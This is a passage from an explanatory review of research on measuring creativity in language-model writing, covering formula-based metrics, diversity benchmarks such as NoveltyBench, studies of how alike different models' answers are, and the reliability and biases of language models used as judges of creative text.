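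Success on the synopses is limited evidence that a formula measures creativity, because the test labelled a synopsis "creative" if a person wrote it. Annotators judged the human synopsis more creative in 88 of 100 pairs, so the label is reasonable on average. But a formula that detected only the habits of machine prose would pass the same test, and the Creativity Index is very good at detecting them. Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that it identified machine text better than DetectGPT, the strongest existing detector that needs no training examples, and better than the strongest trained detector in five of six domains. A harder test would be to separate good human synopses from dull human ones.

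The index also depends on the run lengths included in the average. With one corpus, human synopses led by 0.19 when Lu, Liu and colleagues averaged over lengths 5 to 7, and by 0.09 when they extended the range to 11. The lead shrinks because few texts contain long matches, so uniqueness approaches 1 for nearly all of them as L grows. Ana's sentence, for example, averages 0.6 over lengths 5 to 8 and 0.8 over lengths 5 to 12. The index depends on the corpus as well. At length 5, the same human synopses scored 0.65 against one collection of web text and 0.48 against another.

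The most informative experiment used three synopses of each film, one from Wikipedia and two from spoiler sites. The plots were identical, so a measure of original ideas should have given all three the same score. But the index ranged from 0.65 to 0.72 across the three sources, a difference more than a third as large as the gap between human and machine synopses. The share of texts with a common template ranged from 5% to 85%.

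Lu, Liu and colleagues then tried to measure ideas more directly. They had a language model extract the five most distinct concepts from each text and averaged the semantic distances between them, much as the Divergent Association Task does with nouns. On 30 creative and 30 uncreative texts per domain, the creative set scored slightly higher for synopses (0.447 to 0.421), the two sets were level for practical problems, and the creative set scored lower for research papers. The distance between a story's concepts probably isn't a good measure of its originality, because a story about closely related things, such as a widow, a letter and a funeral, may be new, and one about a pirate, a spreadsheet and a volcano may just be random.

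In the study by Tutone and colleagues at Bologna, scores from formulas that measure wording also had almost no correlation with readers' ratings of creativity.

### One story and ten like it

All these formulas score one text at a time, although they may need a corpus to compare it with, but Torrance's originality and flexibility apply to sets of answers. A machine-generated story can seem original when read alone, even if it is one of a hundred near-copies.

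Suppose two models each write ten stories about a lighthouse keeper. In eight of Model A's stories, the keeper discovers that his lamp is guiding ships that sank a century ago. In another he teaches a seal to ring the fog bell, and in the last he burns his wife's letters. Model B's stories use five plainer ideas twice each, including a rescue in a storm and the keeper's last day before a machine replaces him. A reader rates each of Model A's stories 8 out of 10 and each of Model B's 6 out of 10.

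| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of each story | 8 | 6 |
| Different ideas in ten stories | 3 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Utility in NoveltyBench | 3.1 | 4.1 |

An expert who read one story from each model would prefer Model A, but an editor who read all twenty might well prefer Model B, which also does better on the measures in the last two rows.

Semantic entropy is the measure of divergent thinking in the framework by Tan and colleagues. They sample ten answers from a model and group those that mean the same thing, which they take to be the case when each answer implies the other. They then calculate

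probability of an idea = sum of the probabilities of the answers that express it

semantic entropy = −(sum over ideas of probability × log probability)

If all ten lighthouse stories from a model are equally probable, Model A's three ideas have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.64 (using natural logarithms). Model B's five ideas have a probability of 0.2 each, which gives 1.61. Ten different ideas would give the maximum, 2.30.

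In practice the answers aren't equally probable. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so if one 100-word answer averages 0.55 per word and another 0.50, the first gets nearly 14,000 times the weight. Without an adjustment for length, one answer could then far outweigh nine others and push the entropy towards zero, however varied they were. Tan and colleagues limit the problem by working in short steps. For each step of a story, they sample ten continuations, compute the entropy and add the most probable continuation to the story. The final score is the average over the steps, so it describes how varied a model's possible continuations are as it writes, but doesn't directly describe how different ten finished stories would be.

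To test the measure against human judgment, three annotators compared models on 50 practical problems and chose the one with the greater range of ideas. The measure agreed with the majority with a kappa of 0.56. Average similarity between the answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, had a kappa of 0.49, and counts of distinct words and word pairs had kappas of 0.37 and 0.34. The lead over embeddings is small for 50 problems, and the test didn't include stories, but the results suggest that grouping answers by meaning works better than counting words.

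Tan and colleagues use semantic entropy to score creativity, but other researchers developed it to detect hallucinations. They reasoned that a model which gives many different answers to a factual question probably doesn't know the right one. Tan and colleagues argue that variety has a different meaning when a question has many good answers. But a confused model also gives varied answers, so they separately score how well a story fulfils its task.

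### NoveltyBench

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names is the same answer. They labelled 1,100 pairs by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The main text reports an accuracy of 79% and an appendix reports 71%, so the counts that follow are approximate.

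Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers each prompt ten times, and the first score is the number of different answers. The second, utility, also takes account of quality. It assumes that after reading each answer, a user asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8:

utility = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p¹⁰) × sum of p^(position − 1) × quality, counting only answers that are new

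For the lighthouse stories, suppose that Model A's new ideas appear in the first, fourth and eighth stories, and Model B's in the first, second, third, fifth and eighth. Model A's sum is (1 + 0.51 + 0.21) × 8, or about 13.8, and Model B's is (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.21) × 6, or about 18.4. Multiplying by 0.224, the value of the fraction, gives the 3.1 and 4.1 in the table. If p were 0, only the first story would count and Model A would score higher, 8 to 6, so which model is better depends on how many stories someone intends to read.

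| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Among these 20 models from 2024, the smaller ones gave more varied answers. But variety alone isn't enough for high utility. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers and still had lower utility than GPT-4o because many of its answers were poor.

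Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five of GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt were Silver Mist, Silvermist twice, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The eight people gave more varied answers than most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at one university.

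Telling the models to act as producers of unique answers helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer while the earlier ones were still in the conversation worked much better, and raised three leading models to about the level of the eight people. So the models could produce varied answers, but didn't when each request started a new conversation. Most people use them that way, since one user can't see what another received.

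Zhang and colleagues point out that a person asked ten times for the best car of 2023 would name the same car each time. Expecting more variety from one model than from one person may be unfair. A fairer test is whether different models differ as much as different people do.

### Are different models' answers alike?

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared 102 people recruited online with seven models from seven companies. All took the Alternate Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task and Forward Flow, a test of association chains. A program then measured the semantic distance between the answers of each pair of people and each pair of models.

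| Test | Originality of one test-taker, models / people | Distance between test-takers, models / people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.711 / 0.696 | 0.459 / 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 / 0.637 | 0.534 / 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 / 0.753 | 0.665 / 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but as a group they were much more alike than the people were on all three tests. This agrees with Schapiro and colleagues' finding that a model's score on a test of single answers doesn't predict how varied its answers are.

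Wenger and Kenett tested whether the models' answers were alike in format rather than in ideas. Adjusting the prompt until the models' answers were about as long as people's hardly changed the gap in variety between models and people. Comparing only one-word uses reduced it from 0.28 to 0.14, which suggests that phrasing accounted for about half of it. Telling the models that they would receive $200 for the highest creativity score raised the distance between them to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people. Five of Meta's Llama models were about as far from each other as models from different companies, so switching to another company's model may add little variety.

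Seven models make only 21 pairs. The published significance tests treat these pairs as independent, although each model appears in six of them, so the p-values are too small. But the gaps are very large, and they agree with D K and Hatzel's result for very short stories.

### The Hivemind dispute

A better-known study makes a similar claim on weaker evidence. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations, chose 100 of them, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They then measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth,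 Transform Yourself."

The study's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 answers seemed to form two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, first object that Jiang and colleagues compared these similarities with the wrong baseline, pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, because they share a subject and usually a length and tone. Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, compared with at least 61% of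 all same-request pairs in the original data. The models' answers are therefore more alike than answers expressing different ideas, but by much less than the first comparison implied. Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper to say that the unrelated pairs are only a reference for scale.

The reanalysis also shows that the chart was misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to identify what each answer in the original data shared by Jiang and colleagues compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the answers, while weaving, at about 3%, was one of many rare metaphors. This corrects the description of the answers but hardly makes them look more varied.

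The most serious objection is the lack of a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of people might choose the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers but did not use them because they suspected that most were machine-written. Wenger and Kenett's study and D K and Hatzel's both include human comparisons, so they are better evidence that models are unusually alike.

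Jiang and colleagues first concluded that the remedy must lie in how companies train models. To test whether a new prompt could help, Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure, roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers varied, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. Among the answers that a language model could sort by idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The embedding measure therefore reflected a lot of new phrasing but perhaps very few new ideas. Rewording a text exposes the same weakness in the Creativity Index.

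### What the measures are good for

The Creativity Index is most useful for finding copied wording. Lu, Sclar and colleagues searched for the 50 web documents that overlapped most with each passage, and these accounted for 67% of the words in machine passages and 43% in human ones. A publisher could use the same search to see which pages a suspicious paragraph resembles. An editor can use templates and counts of distinct words to see that a writer or model relies on the same sentence pattern.

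Measures computed over a set of answers can show whether a model repeats itself, which a reader can't tell from a single story. A company that updates its model could run *NoveltyBench* before and after the update to learn whether the new version has started giving different users the same story. It would still need readers to judge whether the stories are good.

None of these measures accounts for what a story means or how it affects the reader. The formula that gives Ana's sentence 6.4 would give the same score if the slap had hit the right child. The set measures come closer because they group answers by idea, but they would count "the keeper guides drowned ships home" as one idea whether the story is moving or ridiculous.

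How much variety people want also depends on the request. Zhang and colleagues note that someone who asks for medical advice is better off with consistent answers. Someone who asks for one bedtime story loses little if a thousand other families received the same one, but the repetition is a problem for a magazine editor who receives all thousand copies.

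## Can a language model judge creativity?

Formulas don't account for what a story means. A language model can process the whole text and answer questions about it, so researchers have tried using one as the judge instead of an expert. If this worked, answering the 14 questions of the TTCW would take seconds per story instead of half an hour.

### The 2023 attempt

Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, which had written 36 of the 48 stories in their trial. Each prompt contained the story, the explanation of the test, the question and an instruction to work step by step. For the test of setting, for example, a model had to list the elements that appealed to each of the five senses, form an overall view, and then answer yes or no. The researchers compared every answer with the majority verdict of the three experts who had read the story.

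The average kappa was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude, so all three agreed with the experts about as often as random answers would. GPT-4 did best on originality in thought (0.31) and perspective (0.26). Claude did worst on scene and exposition, where it agreed with the experts less often than chance (−0.23). Adding examples of expert answers to the prompts for a couple of the tests made no real difference.

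These results are worse than they look. The *New Yorker* stories passed so much more often than the machine stories that a judge could have scored well just by telling the two groups apart. Going by the published pass rates, answering yes to every question about the 12 magazine stories and no to every question about the other 36 would have given an average kappa of about 0.7. The models' answers barely separated Murakami's work from GPT-3.5's, so they missed more than fine distinctions between similar stories.

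Earlier work had found GPT-4 fairly good at marking creative answers of under 100 words, but Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that this ability did not extend to longer texts. The three models they tested are long out of date, so the result now matters mainly as the starting point for later attempts.

### Comparing each story with a reference

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, kept the 14 questions but had the judge compare each story with the *New Yorker* story written from the same plot, instead of deciding whether it passes. For each question, the judge chooses one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" (+2) through "the same" (0) to "significantly worse" (−2).

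The judge makes each comparison twice, with the two stories in opposite orders. This matters because a model's choice can depend on which text comes first. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that can also handle images, cites several papers in which simply reordering the answers changed the verdict. Li and colleagues then add the two scores:

total = score with the story first + score with the story second

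The story passes the test if its total is −2 or higher. If the judge finds the story's ending slightly worse both times, it gets −1 twice and just passes. If one of the two verdicts is "significantly worse" instead, the total is −3 and it fails. The cutoff is lenient because the magazine's stories usually pass by a wide margin. The story's score is the number of tests it passes out of 14.

Li and colleagues used these scores to rank the three machine stories for each plot, then compared the rankings with the experts'. The best judge, Claude 3.5, ordered 75% of story pairs the same way the experts did. The best models using the 2023 prompt did so for 64%.

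These percentages come from 36 comparisons, because each of the 12 plots had three machine stories, which make three pairs. The new method got 27 right and the old one 23, a difference that could easily be luck. It is also unclear how much judgement a score of 27 requires, since GPT-3.5's stories passed about one test on average and the other two models' stories about four. If GPT-3.5's story was the weaker one in 21 of the 24 pairs that included it, a rule that always ranked GPT-3.5 last and chose at random in the other 12 pairs would also get about 27 right.

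The researchers also chose the cutoff by trying four values on these same stories. The table gives the rank correlation between each judge's ranking and the experts', averaged over the 12 plots.

| Judge | 2023 prompt | Cutoff −3 | Cutoff −2 | Cutoff −1 | Cutoff 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2-72B | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

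Every cutoff beat the 2023 prompt for all three judges, so tuning exaggerates the improvement but can't account for all of it. The choice of a five-point scale has the same weakness. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, the correlation was 0.22 on five points, −0.07 on three and 0.01 on seven. A sound method shouldn't depend that much on the number of options, so some of the variation is probably noise.

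The gain may come mainly from a change to the prompt rather than from the reference story. Li and colleagues also prompted the judge to analyse the text before giving its verdict. For Claude 3.5, that change alone raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.45, and adding the reference raised it only to 0.49.

A second test used a collection of 50 texts written from five storylines, with GPT-4's stories as the references. Qwen2-72B's accuracy rose from 72% to 78% with the new method, while GPT-4o scored 78% with or without it.

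Even if the gain is real, the method needs a good story with the same plot for comparison. Researchers can get one by starting from a published story and extracting its plot, but an editor reading submissions has no such story.

### Top marks for every machine story

The 2023 trial compared machine stories with stories from a famous magazine. Tutone and colleagues used more ordinary human stories and stories from much newer models. They randomly selected 100 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 write 20 stories each from 100 other prompts on the forum. The machine stories had to be 200 to 500 words long.

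Human readers and a language model rated each story, with its author hidden, from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. These included Torrance's four dimensions, Boden's novelty, surprise and value, and overall creativity. The definitions mix the old and new senses of Torrance's terms. For instance, fluency means smooth language and an easy flow of ideas, and originality means the "statistical rarity of the approach" compared with other texts on the same topic.

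The readers were 115 volunteers, from professors to people with no connection to a university, and they gave 441 sets of marks, about 2.2 per story. The judge, Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, marked each quality in a separate prompt because when the researchers had asked for all 11 marks together, a high mark for one quality seemed to raise the others.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
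|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers rated the two groups of stories similarly, with significant differences only in elaboration and authenticity, where the machine stories scored higher. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. It gave all 100 of them the top score of 5 for creativity, so those scores cannot show which of the five models writes the most creative stories.

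Part of the problem may be the wording of the judge's scale. The prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality, whereas the readers' scale ran from poor to excellent. Most competent stories contain some clear evidence of creativity, so a judge that applied this definition literally might give most of them a 5. That would explain the high marks, but not why the machine stories got higher ones.

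The bias is easiest to see where the judge used more of the scale. The judge rated machine stories 0.57 higher than human stories on fluency and 0.64 higher on flexibility, while the readers rated them 0.19 higher on both. On overall creativity, the judge's gap of 0.10 is almost the same as the readers' 0.11, but the judge gave the human stories 4.90, which left no room for a larger gap.

### Which human stories were better?

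A judge that overrates machine stories could still be useful for ranking human ones. To test this, Tutone and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between the judge's marks and the readers' for the 100 human stories. Tau measures how often the two sets of marks put a pair of stories in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

Tau between the judge and the readers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.23 would mean that they ranked about 62% of pairs in the same order, and 0.01 is no better than chance. The judge did best on elaboration, which depends partly on length and the amount of detail.

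The readers' marks are an unreliable standard, though, because each story had only 2.2 readers on average and general readers often disagree about stories. If any two readers' marks for the same stories correlated at 0.2, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average mark of a very large group of readers would correlate at only about 0.6 with the average of two or three. Low agreement with these marks is therefore partly due to disagreement among the readers, and a larger panel would give a fairer test.

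Readers' and the judge's creativity marks also seem to measure different things. Stories that readers marked high for creativity tended to get high marks from them for novelty, originality, surprise and value as well. The judge's creativity marks correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with its own marks for surprise. The judge also tended to give lower originality marks to stories with high perplexity, meaning those whose text Llama itself predicted poorly. The machine stories probably cause some of this, since they are likely to be predictable and got top marks.

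Tutone and colleagues also compared the readers' marks with the formulas, this time using all 200 stories. The Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with rated creativity and no higher than 0.11 with any other quality. Perplexity correlated at −0.23 with effectiveness, so readers tended to rate predictable stories as slightly more effective. The highest positive correlation was 0.29, between elaboration and a measure of how repetitive a story's grammar is. To calculate this measure, a program replaces every word with its part of speech and records how far a file-compression tool can shrink the result. None of these formulas can replace readers, at least for stories like these.

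Some features of the study limit what it can show about stories in general. Most of the readers were Italian, and anyone who chose the Italian version of a human story read a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made the human stories sound more like machine ones. The researchers also used a single judge, a model older than all five writers. A stronger judge might do better, and they propose testing one in later work.

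### Self-preference

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's bias self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output. But Llama had written none of the stories, and it favoured the work of five other companies' models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for an AI dental-hygiene coach, offers a likely explanation. It cites evidence that a judge favours familiar text, whether or not a model from its own family wrote it. D K and Hatzel found that leading models write similar stories, so a story by Claude or Gemini may be almost as familiar to Llama as one of its own.

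Self-preference is hard to prove, since a model may prefer its own stories to another model's because they are better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* makes this objection to earlier experiments that had a model compare its own text with another's. A convincing test needs outside evidence of quality. Tutone and colleagues had some, since their readers rated the two groups about equally. Outside opinion also contradicts EQ-Bench's judge, which ranked *New Yorker* stories below machine ones.

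### Longer answers, higher marks

Familiar style and length are two possible causes of the bias. Researchers can test for the effect of length by shortening the answers. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, using the Alternate Uses Task, where answers are short enough to reduce to their central idea.

In one dataset, 81 psychology students had three minutes each to name unusual uses for a shoe and for a fork, speaking their answers aloud. GPT-4o took the same test in 81 separate chats. The students produced 1,265 valid answers and GPT-4o 3,548, for a total of 4,813. Two trained raters, who didn't know where the answers came from, had already scored each answer's originality from 1 to 5.

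Domanti and colleagues then had three programs mark the same answers. Two of them, OCSAI and CLAUS, are specialised scorers: language models trained on answers to this task and human marks for those answers. CLAUS was trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. The third program, GPT-4o, received the same instructions as the human raters.

They also divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half. The raters put GPT-4o between the two halves, but all three programs put it above both.

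Next, the researchers cut every answer to its core idea. In an example from an earlier study, a use for a shoe that involved filling it with sand, adding pebbles and making a rake from toothpicks would become "portable Zen garden". All three programs gave the more creative students' shortened answers higher marks than GPT-4o's, though OCSAI's difference could have been due to chance. GPT-4o's average mark for its own answers fell from 3.49 to 2.06.

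Domanti and colleagues overstate their result for one of the three programs when they conclude that the programs' preference for machine answers disappeared once they controlled for elaboration. For each scorer, they split the students into an upper and a lower half using that scorer's own marks. Comparing the upper half with all of GPT-4o's attempts therefore favours the students. The table shows GPT-4o's lead over the students as a whole, using the simple average of the two halves. A negative number means that the students were ahead.

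| Scorer | GPT-4o's lead, full answers | GPT-4o's lead, core ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −0.05 | not marked |
| OCSAI | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CLAUS | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | −0.35 |

CLAUS's preference vanished and GPT-4o's reversed, but OCSAI kept about two-thirds of its preference.

This helps explain an apparent conflict with an earlier study, *Generative artificial intelligence models outperform students on divergent and convergent thinking assessments* (Arora, Thabane and colleagues, 2025), which compared 46 people with three models, including GPT-4o. That study also cut the machine answers to their core ideas, and the models still scored higher. But it used OCSAI to score the answers, the only program that also still scored the machine higher in Domanti and colleagues' data. The two studies differ more in how they grouped the people than in their results.

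In two other experiments, score gaps shrank when wordiness was reduced or accounted for. *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Min Tang and colleagues with 202 university students in Germany. Human judges rated the ideas of students working in pairs above those of students working with ChatGPT, but the automated scorer OCSAI reversed the order. Tang's group traced this to the length of the ChatGPT-assisted answers and named the effect elaboration bias. According to Domanti and colleagues, allowing for length greatly reduced the advantage. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban reworded the answers of seven models to be less wordy while keeping the ideas, which reduced the typical gap between the models and 30 people from 1.46 to 0.80 standard deviations.

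These experiments suggest that length and wordiness cause a large part of the preference for machine answers, about half of it in Urban and colleagues' study. The rest could come from bias towards some other feature of machine style, or the machine ideas could be more original. Human ratings of the core ideas could help decide between these explanations, but the raters in Domanti and colleagues' study never marked the core ideas. The marks they originally gave offer little detail, since 94% of them were a 2.

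Shortening an answer to its core can also remove what made it creative. One student suggested using a fork as a bridge in an anthill, so that ants could cross from one side to the other. Shortened to "bridge", the answer would lose nearly all its originality. Torrance included elaboration among his four dimensions of creativity, so a scorer isn't always wrong to reward detail, though it is when the detail adds nothing, as in a long sentence about a donkey and a horse going into space.

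Domanti and colleagues' data show that a program can agree well with people about human answers but badly once machine answers are included, which matters for how developers test these programs. In earlier studies, OCSAI's marks correlated with people's at up to 0.81. Here the correlation was 0.59 for the students' answers and only 0.28 for all the answers together.

### What models and people count as creative

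Most of these results show how closely a judge agrees with people. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why language models and people agree or disagree. They started from 26 standards that, according to earlier research, people use to judge creative ideas. Some concern the idea itself, such as whether it is novel or enjoyable, and others concern its context, such as whether it has a well-known brand or is fashionable.

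Six models rated how important each standard was. On average, they rated 17 of the 26 as important. Their ratings were closest to people's on novelty and furthest on context, where credibility was the only one of five standards rated important on average. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each used 20 standards, DeepSeek V3 and Baidu's ERNIE each used 14, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 12, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 11.

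A model may not mark ideas by the standards it rates as important, so Lyu and colleagues also had the models judge 1,103 ideas that 293 people had written, mostly solutions to business and environmental problems. The models' average mark correlated at 0.50 with the average mark of three trained human judges. GPT-4.1 mini agreed most with the human judges (0.52), and Claude and Gemini agreed least (0.41 each). Models that used more standards agreed better with the judges, which fits the researchers' account, but with only six models the pattern could have other causes.

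A third experiment tested the effect of context directly by having people and models rate 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some people read only a product's description, while others also read a sentence about, for example, its brand or how fashionable it was. The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 on average and the models' by 0.01. Fashionability had the largest effect on people's ratings, at 0.33, followed by a brand name, at 0.29.

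Whether a judge should ignore a work's surroundings depends on the purpose. Lyu and colleagues point out that someone screening research proposals may want a judge who ignores the applicant's fame, while a company choosing a product needs to know whether customers will find it credible. For short stories, ignoring the surroundings seems mostly an advantage, and researchers already hide writers' names from human readers for the same reason. But a judge still needs to know what other writers have done, since originality depends on that comparison.

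The study did not test for bias towards machine text, since people wrote all the ideas. Its correlation of 0.50 is close to the 0.59 that OCSAI reached on the students' answers, and both are consistent with model judges doing moderately well on short ideas by people. Agreement was much weaker on the longer human stories in Tutone and colleagues' study, though the researchers there used a different measure of correlation.

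### Judges fitted to individual readers

Experts disagree about stories, so a judge that matches their average verdict may not match any individual expert's. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual experts' verdicts instead. They used the answers to five of the 14 questions in the 2023 trial: the three on originality and those on perspective and plot turns. Three experts judged each of the 48 stories, giving 720 verdicts.

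The method has two stages:

1. A small language model estimates how likely a given expert is to answer yes, first from the story, the question and a label for the expert, and then from the story, the question and the reasons that the expert wrote. The difference between the two estimates is the "curiosity score", which shows how far the expert's reasons shifted the prediction.
2. A second model receives the story, the question and the curiosity score, and predicts yes or no.

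The predictions correlated with the experts' verdicts at between 0.52 and 0.61, depending on model size. GPT-5, given one example of each expert's answers, reached 0.24 and answered "no" too often.

However, an expert's reasons usually reveal the verdict. Someone who writes that a story is full of stock phrases has clearly answered no to the question about clichés. A score that depends on those reasons therefore reveals much of the answer, and there are no reasons to use for a story the expert hasn't read. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues say that at the prediction stage the method starts from only the story and the question, but they don't explain where it gets the half of the formula that depends on the reasons.

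Another weakness is that the method has only three labels, one for each of the three verdicts on a story, although ten experts took part in the trial. At least one label must therefore stand for several experts, so it is doubtful that the model learned any one expert's taste.

Answering yes for every *New Yorker* story and no for every machine story would do as well as the best of these judges. The five tests' published pass rates imply that this rule's correlation with the experts' verdicts and its kappa would both be about 0.60, whereas the fitted judges reached kappas between 0.36 and 0.43. The fitted judges may have learned mainly to recognise which stories came from the magazine.

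The idea of fitting a judge to a particular reader still makes sense, because trained readers and the general public can have opposite preferences, and a publisher may want to predict the preferences of only one group. To show that this works, researchers would need to collect many verdicts from each person on stories of similar quality and test the judge on stories that were not used to fit it.

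### When a model judge is usable

None of these studies used a judge as strong as the best current models, which may agree with people more closely. They still show what to check before relying on a model as a judge.

Researchers should first compare the judge's marks with people's on the kind of text it will mark. The marks may match on the Alternate Uses Task but not on stories, or on human writing but not on machine writing. The human raters should be the readers whose opinion the judge is meant to predict. Hou and colleagues, for example, validated their model judges before using them in *CreativityPrism*.

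The sample has to be large enough to estimate the judge's accuracy precisely. With 36 comparisons, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin falls to about 4 points. Anyone who tunes the prompt or a cutoff on some stories should measure accuracy on others.

The judge should also outperform a simple rule, such as preferring the longer text or the one from the better-known source, because otherwise its scores add nothing to that rule. Testing several models or drafts at similar lengths makes the length rule useless, so the results are easier to interpret.

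The judge also needs to give a spread of marks. If nearly every story gets a 5, it can't rank them, and the usual remedy is to have it compare two stories at a time, in both orders. Its marks need to be compared with people's even if they are repeatable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also cites one in which several small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than a single large judge, so a mixed panel is worth trying.

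Comparisons between human and machine stories need the most caution, because the bias has appeared most often in them. Human readers should judge whether a machine's stories are more creative than people's until researchers have tested the particular model judge for this bias.

Comparing drafts or versions of one model is safer than comparing machine text with human text, since any preference for machine text applies to all of them. A version that writes longer stories could still score unfairly well. Even a moderately accurate judge can save work in these comparisons. If its marks correlate with people's at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the texts in its top half will also be in the people's top half. A researcher with 1,000 stories and time to read 100 could use such a judge to discard the weakest, provided that losing some good stories doesn't matter much, but it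 would be a poor way to choose a prizewinner.

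## Can creativity be measured separately from quality?

When readers give a story a high mark for creativity, they may only mean that they thought it was good. Some overlap between creativity and quality scores is unavoidable, because the standard definition of creativity requires effectiveness as well as originality. But if the two scores are almost perfectly correlated, measuring creativity adds almost nothing to what a researcher already knows from the quality scores.

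A simple model shows how much overlap to expect. Suppose creativity is the average of novelty and quality, and both scores have the same spread. If r is the correlation between novelty and quality, then

correlation between creativity and quality = √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

| Correlation between novelty and quality | Correlation between creativity and quality |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
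| 0.9 | 0.97 |

Creativity correlates with quality at 0.71 even when novelty and quality are unrelated, so a correlation of about 0.7 doesn't show that a test is bad. At a correlation of 0.97, the novelty score almost duplicates the quality score. Measurement errors lower correlations, so two imprecise scores that correlate at 0.7 may measure qualities that are more closely related than that.

Correlations across models can also be misleading. Large models do better than small ones at nearly everything, so novelty and quality may rise together across models even if individual stories are often high in one and low in the other. Someone who wants to know whether a particular story is creative or just good needs the correlation across stories.

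### Twelve tests out of fourteen

Only three of the 14 TTCW tests are about originality. A story that passes 12 tests must pass at least one of those three, but it may pass only the one about cliché. A well-made story with a familiar idea, told in the usual way, could therefore score 12. So could a story with a new idea and a new form but a weak ending and only one viewpoint. A total of 12 is good evidence that a story is well written but weak evidence that it is original.

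The 2023 trial can't show whether the originality questions add anything to a judgement of quality, because the *New Yorker* story nearly always came first in the experts' preference rankings and usually did best on originality too. Separating the two would require stories that are equally good but differ in originality, or equally original but differ in quality.

### Seventeen scores for seventeen models

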